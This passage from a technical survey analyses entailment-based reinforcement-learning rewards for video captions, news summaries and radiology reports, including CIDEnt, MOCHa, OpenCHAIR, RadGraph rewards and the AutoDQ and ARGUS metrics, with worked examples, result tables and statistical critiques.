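| MSR-VTT, CIDEnt | 40.5 | 28.4 | 61.4 | 51.7 | 44.0 | 17% |
| YouTube2Text, cross-entropy | 52.4 | 35.0 | 71.6 | 83.9 | 68.1 | 21% |
| YouTube2Text, CIDEr | 53.3 | 35.1 | 72.2 | 89.4 | 69.4 | 27% |
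| YouTube2Text, CIDEnt | 54.4 | 34.9 | 72.2 | 88.6 | 71.6 | 23% |

On both datasets, CIDEr training raised all four overlap scores and also the share of captions that failed the entailment check. Rohrbach and colleagues found the same pattern in image captions, using CHAIR instead of an entailment check. CIDEnt training lowered the share to 17% on MSR-VTT, but on YouTube2Text it remained slightly above its starting level. Some of the reduction may come from captions that pass the check without being true, because the same classifier supplied the penalty during training.

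Human judgements are better evidence. For 250 clips from the MSR-VTT test set, an evaluator saw two captions, without knowing which model wrote each, and chose the one more relevant to the video. CIDEr training beat cross-entropy in 21.6% of pairs and lost in 13.6%. CIDEnt beat CIDEr in 18.4% and lost in 11.6%, and the remaining 70% were indistinguishable. The captions were equally readable. On YouTube2Text, the CIDEr score fell slightly with the CIDEnt reward, from 89.4 to 88.6, but evaluators again preferred the CIDEnt captions, by 13.6% to 8.4%.

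These margins rest on few captions. On MSR-VTT, CIDEnt won 46 pairs and lost 29. Pasunuru and Bansal report *p* < 0.03, but a two-sided sign test on those 75 pairs gives about 0.06. Adding the 34 wins and 21 losses on YouTube2Text brings the total to 80 wins and 50 losses, and the same test then gives about 0.01. The preference is therefore probably real, but wins exceed losses by 5 to 7% of clips.

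The models differed in the weight given to cross-entropy as well as in the reward. On MSR-VTT, γ was 0.9995 for CIDEr and 0.9990 for CIDEnt, so cross-entropy had twice the weight in the CIDEnt model. The extra weight might have made that model's captions slightly more like human ones regardless of the reward. On YouTube2Text, however, cross-entropy had less weight in the CIDEnt model than in the CIDEr model, and people still preferred the CIDEnt model's captions.

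CIDEr scores are weak evidence of whether the entailment penalty helped. Three months later, Phan and colleagues reached 54.2 on MSR-VTT with CIDEr alone as the reward, compared with 51.7 for CIDEnt, though their model also used sound and other additional inputs. They cite an earlier comparison in which leading systems scored 52.9 and human captions 50.2. At that level, a higher CIDEr score no longer means that a model's captions are closer to human quality.

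One of Pasunuru and Bansal's examples shows the kind of correction they intended CIDEnt to make. For a clip of a band performing a song, the cross-entropy model generated "A person is playing a video game", the CIDEr model "A band is playing a video game", and the CIDEnt model "A band is performing a song".

An entailment penalty did not make BLEU a good reward. Training on BLEU alone raised BLEU, but people liked the captions less than the cross-entropy model's. Adding the same kind of penalty as in CIDEnt improved both BLEU and the corrected score, yet people still preferred the cross-entropy captions. The penalty only lowers the scores of captions that fail the entailment check, so BLEU alone still ranks those that pass.

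### Effects of a fixed penalty

The penalty is the same size however high the CIDEr score is. The table shows the effect of both values of λ on the false captions from training that Pasunuru and Bansal list, with all scores multiplied by 100.

| Sampled caption | Reference | Ent | CIDEr | CIDEr − 45 | CIDEr − 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a panda is eating some fried | a panda is eating some bamboo | 0.14 | 256.8 | 211.8 | 181.8 |
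| a man and a whale are swimming in a pool | a man and a woman is swimming in the pool | 0.02 | 192.5 | 147.5 | 117.5 |
| puppies is melting butter on the pan | a man is spreading some butter in a pan | 0.07 | 140.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 |
| a dog is jumping in cucumbers | the dog is jumping in the snow | 0.03 | 126.2 | 81.2 | 51.2 |
| a monkey pulls a woman | a monkey pulls a dogs tail | 0.04 | 116.4 | 71.4 | 41.4 |
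| a man is cutting meat into potato | a man is cutting the meat | 0.08 | 114.3 | 69.3 | 39.3 |

With the MSR-VTT penalty, all six captions stay above the cross-entropy model's average of 44.6 on that dataset. With the YouTube2Text penalty, four fall below the model's average of 83.9 on that dataset, but the panda and whale captions stay above it. If the baseline were close to the average, training would still make those two captions more probable. For the panda caption with the MSR-VTT settings, the penalty would reduce the difference between reward and baseline by only about a fifth, from 2.12 to 1.67.

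The actual baseline may have been higher. Pasunuru and Bansal trained a small model to predict the baseline from the captioning network's internal state, which reflects the clip and the words generated so far. If the panda clip was easy and most of its captions scored above 212, training would have made the false one less probable.

Over many samples the baseline cancels out, and what matters is how a caption's reward compares with those of the model's other captions for the same clip. A true caption that passes the check beats a false one that fails it only if

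$$\text{CIDEr}_{\text{true}} > \text{CIDEr}_{\text{false}} - \lambda$$

The penalty thus reverses the order only when the false caption outscores the true one by less than λ. In Rohrbach and colleagues' example, the caption with the bench scored 0.33 higher, so a penalty of 0.45 would have put the correct caption first. But any true caption of the panda clip with a CIDEr score below 212 would still rank below "a panda is eating some fried".

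The penalty also changes when guessing pays. With the same symbols as before, naming the uncertain object gives a higher expected reward only if

$$q > \frac{V - W + \lambda}{R - W + \lambda}$$

For *R* = 2.0, *W* = 1.0 and *V* = 0.9, a penalty of 0.45 raises the required probability from zero to 24% if the classifier catches every wrong guess and accepts every correct one. A model trained on this reward would still gain by naming an object with only a 25% chance of being right.

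A much larger penalty would discourage such guesses, but it would also make the classifier's mistakes more harmful. If every failed caption received the same constant reward, the model would learn nothing from the differences among them. Pasunuru and Bansal subtract λ to keep those differences. A caption that fails the check can still get a higher reward by sharing more words with the references, which helps early in training when many captions fail. But the full penalty applies to any entailment score below the threshold, so captions scoring 0.02 and 0.32 lose the same amount, while one scoring 0.34 loses nothing.

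The rule also doesn't distinguish contradictions from unsupported details. In the basketball example, the caption with football and the one with the brother both fail and lose the same amount. If the brother was in the clip but none of the annotators mentioned him, a model that correctly described him would lose 45 points, in addition to any drop in CIDEr from the extra words.

Vague captions such as "a man is playing a sport" pass the entailment check, and even "a person is doing something" would pass. Only CIDEr scores them low, because they lack the reference's rare words. If a vague caption scores 60 and a specific but wrong one scores 100, the entailment penalty lowers the wrong one to 55, and training then favours the vague one. The favoured caption is more accurate but no longer identifies the sport.

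## Later entailment rewards for captions, summaries and radiology reports

CIDEnt requires entailment, deducts a fixed penalty when the entailment score is below a threshold, and relies on CIDEr to keep captions specific. Later rewards change one or more of these choices. *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka et al., 2023) penalizes contradiction in image captions instead of requiring entailment. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2018) and *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret et al., 2023) reward entailment in news summaries. *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (Miura, Zhang et al., 2020) uses both entailment and contradiction to score chest X-ray reports.

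| Reward | Compared with | Label | How it joins the other terms | Guard against short, vague or garbled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEnt | human captions | entailment | fixed deduction from CIDEr below a threshold | CIDEr, cross-entropy |
| Ben-Kish and colleagues | human captions | contradiction | weighted sum | BERTScore, penalty for drifting from the starting model |
| Pasunuru and Bansal | human summary | entailment | separate reward, in alternate batches | ROUGE, length factor, cross-entropy |
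| Roit and colleagues | source article | entailment | sole reward for content | penalty for drifting from the starting model |
| Miura and colleagues | human report | both | decides which medical terms count as matches | BERTScore, cross-entropy |

### MOCHa

Ben-Kish and colleagues call their method MOCHa. It continues the training of a model that has already learned from human captions. An entailment classifier estimates the probability *p* that a generated caption contradicts a reference, averaged over all the references for the image. The *fidelity* reward is

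$$r_f = 1 - 2p$$

which runs from 1 for no contradiction to −1 for certain contradiction. Because the probabilities of entailment (*e*), neutral (*n*) and contradiction (*c*) add up to 1, this is the same as *e* + *n* − *c*. A neutral caption therefore earns as much as an entailed one.

A caption can avoid contradiction by saying almost nothing, so MOCHa adds an *adequacy* reward, *r*ₐ. This is the version of BERTScore that combines precision and recall, rescaled to run from about −1 to 1. The total reward for a caption *x* is

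$$r(x) = \alpha\, r_f + (1-\alpha)\, r_a - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Here π_θ(*x*) and π₀(*x*) are the probabilities of the caption under the model in training and the starting model. The last term penalizes drift from the starting model. With β = 0.06, the default in the code, it lowers the reward by 0.28 for a caption that has become 100 times as probable. With α = 0.5, the setting in the main experiments, a certain contradiction lowers the reward by 1 compared with no contradiction. In the notes to their code, Ben-Kish and colleagues advise keeping the average logarithm below 5 for their BLIP-Large model, which limits the average penalty to 0.3.

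Both main terms in MOCHa's reward are capped, unlike the CIDEr term in CIDEnt. The false panda caption scored 2.57 on CIDEr, so CIDEnt's deduction of 0.45 made little difference. In MOCHa, word similarity can add at most 1 − α to the reward.

The training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is related to REINFORCE but removes the incentive to change an output's probability by more than a set proportion, here 20%, in one round of updates. For each of 10 images, the model samples 10 captions, and the program subtracts their average reward from each caption's reward before adding the drift penalty.

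### A true detail that the reference leaves out

The basketball captions show what each reward penalizes. The reference is again "a man is playing basketball", and the invented classifier probabilities are unchanged. CIDEnt uses its MSR-VTT penalty.

| Candidate | *e*, *n*, *c* | CIDEnt deduction | MOCHa fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| the guy plays basketball | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0 | 0.98 |
| a man is playing basketball with his brother | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
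| a man is playing football | 0.02, 0.08, 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.80 |

If the brother is on the court, CIDEnt penalizes this true detail as heavily as the wrong sport, while MOCHa's fidelity reward barely falls. If the model invented him, the numbers in the table stay the same, because neither calculation uses the image. Requiring entailment discourages true additions as well as false ones, while penalizing contradiction does little to discourage either. Ben-Kish and colleagues correctly argue that a detail contradicting an accurate reference must be a hallucination, but many hallucinations don't contradict anything an annotator wrote.

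In MOCHa, adding the brother does lower the adequacy term. If the three extra words have a similarity of 0.5 to their closest matches and all other words match perfectly, precision falls to 0.81 and the combined BERTScore to 0.90. The caption with the wrong sport had 0.96 in the earlier example, so BERTScore alone ranks it higher. Assuming that the rescaling turns a score of *F* into 2*F* − 1, and leaving out drift, the total rewards at α = 0.5 are 0.85 for the caption with the brother and 0.06 for the one with football. The caption with the brother would rank higher at any α above about 0.07.

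When there are several references, CIDEnt takes the highest entailment score among them, so it drops its penalty if one annotator mentions the brother. MOCHa averages over the references, which makes it less sensitive to one lucky match but more sensitive to one bad reference. If one of five annotators mistakes the game for handball, a correct caption can lose up to 0.4 of its fidelity reward.

### OpenCHAIR

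CHAIR misses an invented guitar because guitars are not among its 80 object types, and it accepts "duck" for a goose because its synonym list puts both under "bird". Ben-Kish and colleagues built OpenCHAIR to cover a wider range of objects:

1. A language model writes captions in the style of COCO but with more varied objects.
2. An image generator makes a picture for each of 5,000 captions, and people remove the poor matches, about 3% of the total.
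3. The captioning model under test describes each picture.
4. A parser extracts the concrete nouns from this description.
5. A language model reads the original caption and answers whether the picture contains each object.

The score is the share of "no" answers among all "yes" and "no" answers. The collection has about 2,400 object types, and 22% of them occur only once.

Ben-Kish and colleagues checked more than 400 objects by hand for each of four captioning models. In their combined counts, OpenCHAIR missed only 2 of 199 real hallucinations, while CHAIR, in a separate sample, missed 14 of 45. But 167 of the 364 objects that OpenCHAIR marked as hallucinated were in the picture. For BLIP-Large, it marked 17.5% of the objects, although only 7.2% were hallucinated. The generated pictures contain things that their captions don't mention, so OpenCHAIR has the same problem with the brother as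 CIDEnt.

### Results and ablations

| Model | Contradiction probability | OpenCHAIR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Base | 0.206 → 0.176 | 17.6% → 16.4% | 87.5 → 91.3 |
| BLIP-Large | 0.244 → 0.206 | 19.2% → 18.3% | 138.4 → 139.6 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.207 → 0.199 | 17.0% → 16.6% | 144.3 → 144.3 |
| GIT-Base | 0.284 → 0.221 | 24.7% → 22.9% | 128.1 → 128.4 |

Hallucination fell for all four models and CIDEr did not, but the gains on OpenCHAIR are small. Some of them may even come from captions mentioning fewer objects that are in the image but not in the original caption. Ben-Kish and colleagues argue that easy images hide the improvement. For images where BLIP-Large hallucinated an object before or after training, they report a fall of 7 points, or 20%. This is hard to reconcile with the 5% fall on the full set. The captions for those images contain all the hallucinated objects, so the two percentages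 should be close unless training greatly changed how many objects the captions mention.

A comparison with TLC-A, which avoids COCO objects the model is unsure of, shows why a wider range of objects matters. On BLIP-Large, TLC-A lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object on CHAIR from 3.5% to 2.8%, while MOCHa lowered it to 3.1%. However, TLC-A did not change the OpenCHAIR result.

Ben-Kish and colleagues also removed parts of the reward one at a time:

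| Training of BLIP-Large | CIDEr | Contradiction probability | Captions with a hallucinated object (CHAIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 138.4 | 0.244 | 3.5% |
| Full reward | 139.6 | 0.206 | 3.1% |
| Adequacy without fidelity | 142.3 | 0.249 | 4.4% |
| Fidelity without adequacy | 132.9 | 0.174 | 2.3% |
| No drift penalty | 98.9 | 0.135 | 1.9% |
| Self-critical training instead of PPO | 127.6 | 0.212 | 3.8% |

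Training on adequacy alone gave the best CIDEr score and the most hallucinations, the same pattern Rohrbach and colleagues had found with CIDEr as the reward. Training on fidelity alone gave the reverse. For a photograph of a car with surfboards in a field, the fidelity-only model produced the caption "Spectators could enjoy the old fashions of the fifties", which neither describes the scene nor clearly contradicts a description of it. Captions averaged 20.4 words with adequacy alone and 9.7 with fidelity alone.

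Without the drift penalty, the model described a painting of oranges, a bowl, a candle and a pitcher as "a painting of some items". This version has the lowest contradiction probability and hallucination rate in the table, so it would look like the best captioner if judged on those two measures alone.

Later caption rewards also need something to balance fidelity. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) starts with a reward of 1 − CHAIRᵢ. It notes that a model can exploit this reward by naming fewer objects, and extends the reward using a list of the objects in the image. *MVRCap* (2026) combines factuality, conciseness and coverage, and measures coverage by whether a judge can answer questions about a video from the caption alone.

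Most of these newer rewards no longer treat the human caption as the standard of truth. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the three-way form of entailment, but a model with access to the video labels each claim as supported, conflicting or uncertain. *VCap* uses the reference as evidence but lets the image decide what is correct. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) includes a comparison with a judge that scores captions against the image, under an explicit rule that a correct detail must not lose points just because the reference lacks it. Under that rule, the brother counts as a hallucination only if he is not in the image.

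### Summaries: entailment as a separate reward

A summary should follow from its article, so entailment suits summarization at least as well as captioning. Pasunuru and Bansal nevertheless used the human summary as the premise. They had tried the whole article, but it worked less well, probably because their classifier had learned from short premises. They took the entailment probability of each generated sentence, averaged these, and multiplied the result by a length factor:

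$$\text{Entail} = \bar{e} \times \frac{\text{words in the generated summary}}{\text{words in the human summary}}$$

The factor stops very short sentences from earning a misleadingly high reward. A summary with an average entailment of 0.9 but half the human length gets 0.45, less than a full-length summary with an average of 0.6. But the formula has no upper limit, so it can reward padding. A summary twice as long as the human one gets 0.9 with an average entailment of only 0.45.

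The second reward, ROUGESal, is a version of ROUGE-L that gives more weight to important words. To estimate importance, Pasunuru and Bansal trained a model on passages in which people had marked the answers to questions, and used its probability that a word belongs to an answer. They trained the summarizer on ROUGESal and Entail in alternate batches, which they presented as a way to avoid choosing weights. But alternating effectively weights the rewards equally, because if each update is small, two successive updates change the model about as much as one update on the sum of the rewards. The reward that varies more therefore has more influence. *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also criticizes the approach for its lack of finer optimization.

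| Training | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Four-word sequences not in the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 36.07 | 18.27 | 8.8% |
| ROUGE-L reward | 36.66 | 18.93 | 10.2% |
| ROUGESal reward | 37.00 | 19.84 | 9.5% |
| Entail reward | 36.44 | 20.15 | 10.3% |
| ROUGESal and Entail | 37.10 | 20.02 | – |

The model trained with the entailment reward wrote summaries with slightly more new phrases than the cross-entropy model did, so the reward did not lead to more copying. The jump in METEOR may partly reflect longer summaries, since METEOR gives most of its weight to recall.

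For 100 articles, people compared a summary from the combined model with one from an earlier system trained without rewards. They judged the combined model's summary more relevant in 55 cases and the earlier system's in 34. For readability, the split was 54 to 33. A two-sided sign test on relevance gives a p-value of about 0.03. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the entailment reward, because the combined model also used a saliency reward. The entailment reward raised the average score from the classifier only from 27.2% to 29.0%.

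### Summaries: the article as premise

Five years later, Roit and colleagues used the article itself as the premise for an entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters. This was especially important for their main dataset, XSum, which uses the opening sentence of each BBC article as the summary of the rest. That sentence often contains facts the rest does not repeat. When people checked 100 of these human summaries, they judged only 23.6% to be fully supported by the article. A model rewarded for writing text that follows from such a summary would learn to repeat its unsupported details.

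For a summary *y* of an article *x*, the reward is

$$r = (1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailment} \mid x, y) - \alpha \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The logarithm replaces CIDEnt's threshold. Entailment probabilities of 0.02, 0.32 and 0.34 become −3.9, −1.14 and −1.08, so a small change in probability near 0.33 makes only a small difference, and a near-certain failure is penalized far more than a borderline one. The reward contains no ROUGE term and needs no human summary, so only the drift penalty preserves what the model learned from human summaries about relevance and style.

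Roit and colleagues trained one version with α = 0.1 and another with α = 0.2, with more random sampling in the first. Three people rated each summary, answering yes or no to each question:

| Summaries | Supported by the article | Salient | Concise | Average length | Words also in the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human summaries | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 | 68.9% |
| Same, unsupported examples removed | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 20.7 | 69.2% |
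| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 | 72.1% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 | 75.0% |

The share of supported summaries doubled, a much clearer result than the 5 to 7% margins for CIDEnt. Removing unsupported training examples with the same classifier helped far less, so the benefit came from both the classifier and training on the model's own outputs.

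The summaries became 18% shorter and used more of the article's words, but the copied passages remained short. A measure similar to their average length rose only from 0.79 to 0.98 words. Raters found the shorter summaries more salient, so the cuts apparently did not remove important content. Comprehensibility stayed at about 99%.

The classifier was far more lenient than the raters, accepting 63.9% of the summaries before training and 94.7% afterwards. But its acceptance rate rose by 31 points and the raters' by 29, so the model doesn't seem to have improved its score by exploiting the classifier's mistakes. Many of the old mistakes remained. Of 39 summaries from the best model that raters found unsupported, 28 added a small detail such as a name, number or job title. One called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, which was true but not in the article. The classifier accepted most of these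 additions, perhaps because it drew on facts from its own training.

Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed during training with α = 0.2, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 cases the summary had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest. In 13 it had become more general. For example, astronauts who "landed in Florida" had now "returned to Earth". In 16 it made a different claim. A small model with 220 million parameters cut its summaries to half the length of the human ones. Larger models with the same settings changed their length only slightly, so a drift penalty that works for one model may be too weak for another.

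Recent summarization work uses entailment more for checking than for training. The total reward in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) combines topic match with a length term and has no entailment term. *MaxIM* (2026) audits summaries by having a language model label each claim as entailed by the source, contradicted by it or neutral.

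*Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) also uses an entailment reward, to guide a search for answers supported by retrieved documents. The reward weights the probabilities of entailment, neutrality and contradiction separately, with a severe penalty for contradiction, and gives each sentence its highest score across the evidence passages. Taking the highest score undermines the penalty. With weights of 1, 0 and −5, for example, a sentence that one passage flatly contradicts scores −5 against that passage but about 0 against any irrelevant one, and it keeps the higher score.

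### Radiology reports

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, and it can be an emergency. "There is no pneumothorax" and "There is a pneumothorax" share three of their four words, including the only medical term. Radiology reports also list many conditions the patient does not have, so the errors that overlap metrics handle worst are especially likely in these reports.

Miura and colleagues began with a reward for *completeness*. A program finds the medical terms in the generated and human reports, chiefly body parts and observations. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over these terms. This alone would encourage a model to mention diseases whether or not the patient has them. The second version therefore pairs each sentence with the most similar sentence in the other report, according to BERTScore, and applies an entailment classifier:

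| Term appears in the other report | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | counts | counts | doesn't count |
| No | counts | doesn't count | doesn't count |

Suppose a human report reads "There is no pneumothorax. The heart is enlarged." and a generated report is identical except that it says "a pneumothorax". All three medical terms ("pneumothorax", "heart" and "enlarged") match, so the first reward is 1. The second reward falls to 0.67 because the contradiction stops "pneumothorax" from counting as a match in both precision and recall. A neutral sentence gets credit only for terms that the other report also contains, which is a compromise between the rules in CIDEnt and MOCHa.

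A general medical classifier trained on 13,000 sentence pairs from clinical notes labelled only 53.3% of radiology pairs correctly. Miura and colleagues added 6,000 pairs that simple rules had extracted from real reports, which raised accuracy to 77.8% on 480 pairs labelled by experts. The rule for contradictions selected sentences with overlapping terms, at least one of which was negated, so it taught the classifier to distinguish "pneumothorax" from "no pneumothorax". Another rule labelled a left-sided and a right-sided finding as neutral, since a patient can have both. A report that puts an effusion (excess fluid) on the wrong side can therefore still get credit for the word "effusion".

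The table shows results on MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays. A separate program, CheXbert, extracted five conditions from each report and compared them with the human report.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 (harmonic mean) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 48.9 | 41.1 | 44.7 | 76.5 |
| With CIDEr-D | 50.0 | 51.3 | 50.6 | 76.9 |
| With BERTScore | 46.3 | 67.5 | 54.9 | 74.4 |
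| With BERTScore and matching terms | 46.3 | 73.2 | 56.7 | 74.2 |
| With BERTScore, matching terms and entailment | 50.3 | 65.1 | 56.7 | 77.1 |

Miura and colleagues emphasize a gain of 22.1 points in F1 over the best earlier model, which scored 34.6, but entailment contributed none of that gain. Adding the entailment classifier raised precision by 4 points and lowered recall by 8, leaving F1 unchanged. The generated reports listed fewer conditions that patients didn't have but missed more of the conditions they did have. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed disease.

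The human evaluation also provides little evidence about entailment. Two radiologists preferred the new model's reports in 36.5% of comparisons and the earlier model's in 12.0%, but to save money Miura and colleagues tested only the version trained with BERTScore. Better evidence for the entailment check is that its score correlated with clinical accuracy at 0.255 on individual reports, compared with 0.196 for matching terms alone and 0.034 for CIDEr-D.

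### What replaced the entailment classifier in radiology

In *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022) replaced the entailment classifier with a model trained on RadGraph, a collection of 500 reports in which radiologists had marked every body part and observation, and whether each observation was present, absent or uncertain. The model turns any report into a list of such labels. "No pneumothorax" becomes (pneumothorax, absent), which doesn't match (pneumothorax, present), so the reward catches the negation without comparing sentences and risking pairing the wrong two. The uncertainty label helps with another error Miura and colleagues found in their own model, which wrote "There is mild pulmonary edema" where the radiologist had written that edema could not be excluded.

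Before reinforcement learning, the two teams' models had almost the same F1 for the five conditions, 44.8 and 44.7. Afterwards, Delbrouck and colleagues' best model reached 62.2, compared with 56.7 for Miura and colleagues' model. It even scored higher on the entailment-based measure that Miura and colleagues had trained on, 43.3 to 37.9.

RadGraph also needed a safeguard. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* that training on RadGraph alone improved no other score and produced very short reports. They instead used RadCliQ, which combines RadGraph with BERTScore and a comparison of CheXbert's outputs. This raised F1 for the extracted conditions from 49.0 to 57.0, and another metric, not used in training, rose from 29.1 to 32.7. *REVA-PO* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which a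 model trained on RadGraph strings together common medical keywords without grammar. In its experiments, training on BLEU-4 gave better results on the other language and clinical metrics than training on RadGraph, because matching sequences of words at least requires coherent sentences.

Other recent rewards compare reports differently. *ChestX-Reasoner* (2025) rewards the share of clinical observations in the model's reasoning that agree with the human report. *SDR* (Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2026) turns each sentence of the generated and human reports into a vector and rewards a small distance between the two sets, regardless of sentence order. Because this measures similarity, it may have some of BERTScore's trouble with negation.

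Radiology entailment labels are still used to train other checks. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (2025) uses them to mark generated sentences as correct or hallucinated, then trains a verifier on the marked sentences. The verifier judges a new report from its text and the patient's clinical context, without a human report for comparison.

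## Checking long captions claim by claim

A text entails a paragraph only if it entails every claim in it, so a description with one unsupported claim out of twenty fails an entailment check just as it would if all twenty were unsupported. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of following from the reference, a caption with one claim passes 90% of the time, but a caption with twenty passes only 12%. Liu and Wan found a similar gap between sentences and paragraphs in generated video captions.

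A check that nearly every caption fails is also a poor training signal. If all the captions a model samples for a clip fail, CIDEnt's fixed deduction lowers their rewards equally, so it doesn't favor the caption with the fewest errors.

Newer metrics therefore use a language model to break the candidate caption into claims. An entailment check labels each claim against the reference, and a formula combines the labels into a score. The same procedure measures omissions when the claims come from the reference and are checked against the candidate.

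### AutoDQ

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Tarsier*, introduced a metric of this kind called AutoDQ, along with a family of video models. It has four steps:

1. A language model extracts up to ten key events from the candidate. Each event is a short sentence about one action or movement. Scene cuts, camera movements and static details such as clothing don't count.
2. The language model extracts events from the reference in the same way.
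3. It reads the whole reference and labels each candidate event as entailment, neutral or contradiction.
4. It reads the whole candidate and labels each reference event.

Step 3 gives the precision *P* and step 4 the recall *R*:

$$P = \frac{\text{candidate events entailed by the reference}}{\text{all candidate events}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{reference events entailed by the candidate}}{\text{all reference events}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

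Suppose the reference reads "A man dribbles across the court and passes the ball to a woman. She shoots and misses, and he sits down on a bench." The candidate reads "A man in a red shirt dribbles across the court and passes the ball to a woman, who shoots and scores."

| Event | Candidate event, checked against the reference | Reference event, checked against the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| The man dribbles across the court | entailment | entailment |
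| The man passes the ball to the woman | entailment | entailment |
| The woman shoots | entailment | entailment |
| The woman scores | contradiction | – |
| The woman misses | – | contradiction |
| The man sits down on a bench | – | neutral |

Precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5 and F1 is 0.67. The red shirt doesn't affect the score, even if the shirt was actually blue, because a shirt's color isn't an event. An unsupported (neutral) event lowers the score as much as a contradicted one, as in CIDEnt.

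### Scores on DREAM-1K

Wang and colleagues built DREAM-1K, a test collection for AutoDQ with 1,000 clips, 200 each from live-action films, animated films, stock footage, YouTube and short-video apps. Every clip has at least one event that a viewer couldn't identify from a single frame. The clips average 8.9 seconds, and their human-written descriptions average 59 words and 6.3 events.

The table combines scores from 2024 with scores from *Reviso*, a November 2026 paper on video captioning. The 2024 scores relied on GPT-3.5 Turbo for extraction and labelling.

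| Model | Reported in | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLLaVA-34B | 2024 | 38.4 | 22.3 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4V | 2024 | 40.8 | 29.7 | 34.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 37.6 | 34.8 | 36.2 |
| Tarsier-34B | 2024 | 41.4 | 32.4 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 43.4 | 35.7 | 39.2 |
| Tarsier2-7B | 2024 | 41.5 | 38.8 | 40.1 |
| Tarsier2-7B | 2026 | 41.5 | 37.1 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2026 | 30.5 | 37.7 | 33.7 |
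| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 24.7 | 61.8 | 35.2 |

Precision alone would rank PLLaVA-34B above Gemini 1.5 Pro, although its descriptions covered far fewer of the reference events.

GPT-6 Astra has by far the highest recall in the table but the lowest precision, and its F1 is below that of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It is unlikely to be worse than GPT-4o at describing videos. Its descriptions imply about 3.9 of the 6.3 events in an average reference. But if the test kept AutoDQ's limit of ten events, a precision of 24.7% means that the reference supported at most 2.5 of the events extracted from an average description. Some of the matching content must have been outside the ten extracted events or described in more detail than the reference could support. Low precision can therefore result from a short reference as well as from false claims.

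*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) found occasional errors, frequent omissions of camera movement and little description of people's appearance in the DREAM-1K references. The omissions do little harm to AutoDQ scores because AutoDQ ignores camera movement and appearance, but errors about events in the references can make a correct candidate look wrong.

*LFS* (2026) probably has its precision and recall columns swapped. It lists Tarsier2-7B with a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.47, almost the reverse of the figures in the other two papers, and it also reverses the original figures for GPT-4o, GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Pro. F1 is 0.40 either way, because swapping precision and recall doesn't change it.

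Wang and colleagues tested AutoDQ's rankings by asking three annotators to compare pairs of descriptions for 300 of the clips. The annotators preferred Tarsier-34B to PLLaVA-34B by 71.7% to 20.3%, and to GPT-4V by 50.0% to 37.7%, in line with the F1 scores. They slightly preferred Gemini 1.5 Pro to Tarsier-34B, and Tarsier2-7B to GPT-4o, but both margins are small enough to be due to chance. Their instructions were to focus on events and give no extra credit for most static detail, so the test supports AutoDQ as a measure of how well a description covers events, but not of its overall accuracy.

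### ARGUS

Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, check whole sentences, including the static details that AutoDQ leaves out. GPT-4o acts as the judge. It reads the human caption and the candidate, and gives each candidate sentence three labels:

- a *type*, which is summary, visual description or dynamic action
- a *verdict*, which is entailment, contradiction or undetermined (their term for neutral)
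- an *evidence line*, the sentence in the human caption that supports it, if there is one.

The judge is instructed to accept obvious details that the human caption doesn't state. If the caption mentions an aeroplane, for example, the judge should accept that the aeroplane is large.

The labels determine a cost matrix with a row for each candidate sentence *i* and a column for each reference sentence *j*. With *e*ᵢ as the evidence line of sentence *i*, the entries are

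$$C_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i \text{ is an entailed summary or visual description} \\ 0 & \text{if } i \text{ is an entailed action and } j = e_i \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A sentence that the human caption doesn't entail therefore costs 1, whether it is contradicted or only undetermined. Actions must also come in the right order. The program matches each candidate sentence to a reference sentence, and adds a penalty of λ = 0.1 for every pair of entailed actions whose matches are in reverse order. It finds the cheapest matching one sentence at a time:

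$$D(i,j) = C_{ij} + \min_k \big[D(i-1,k) + \lambda\,V\big]$$

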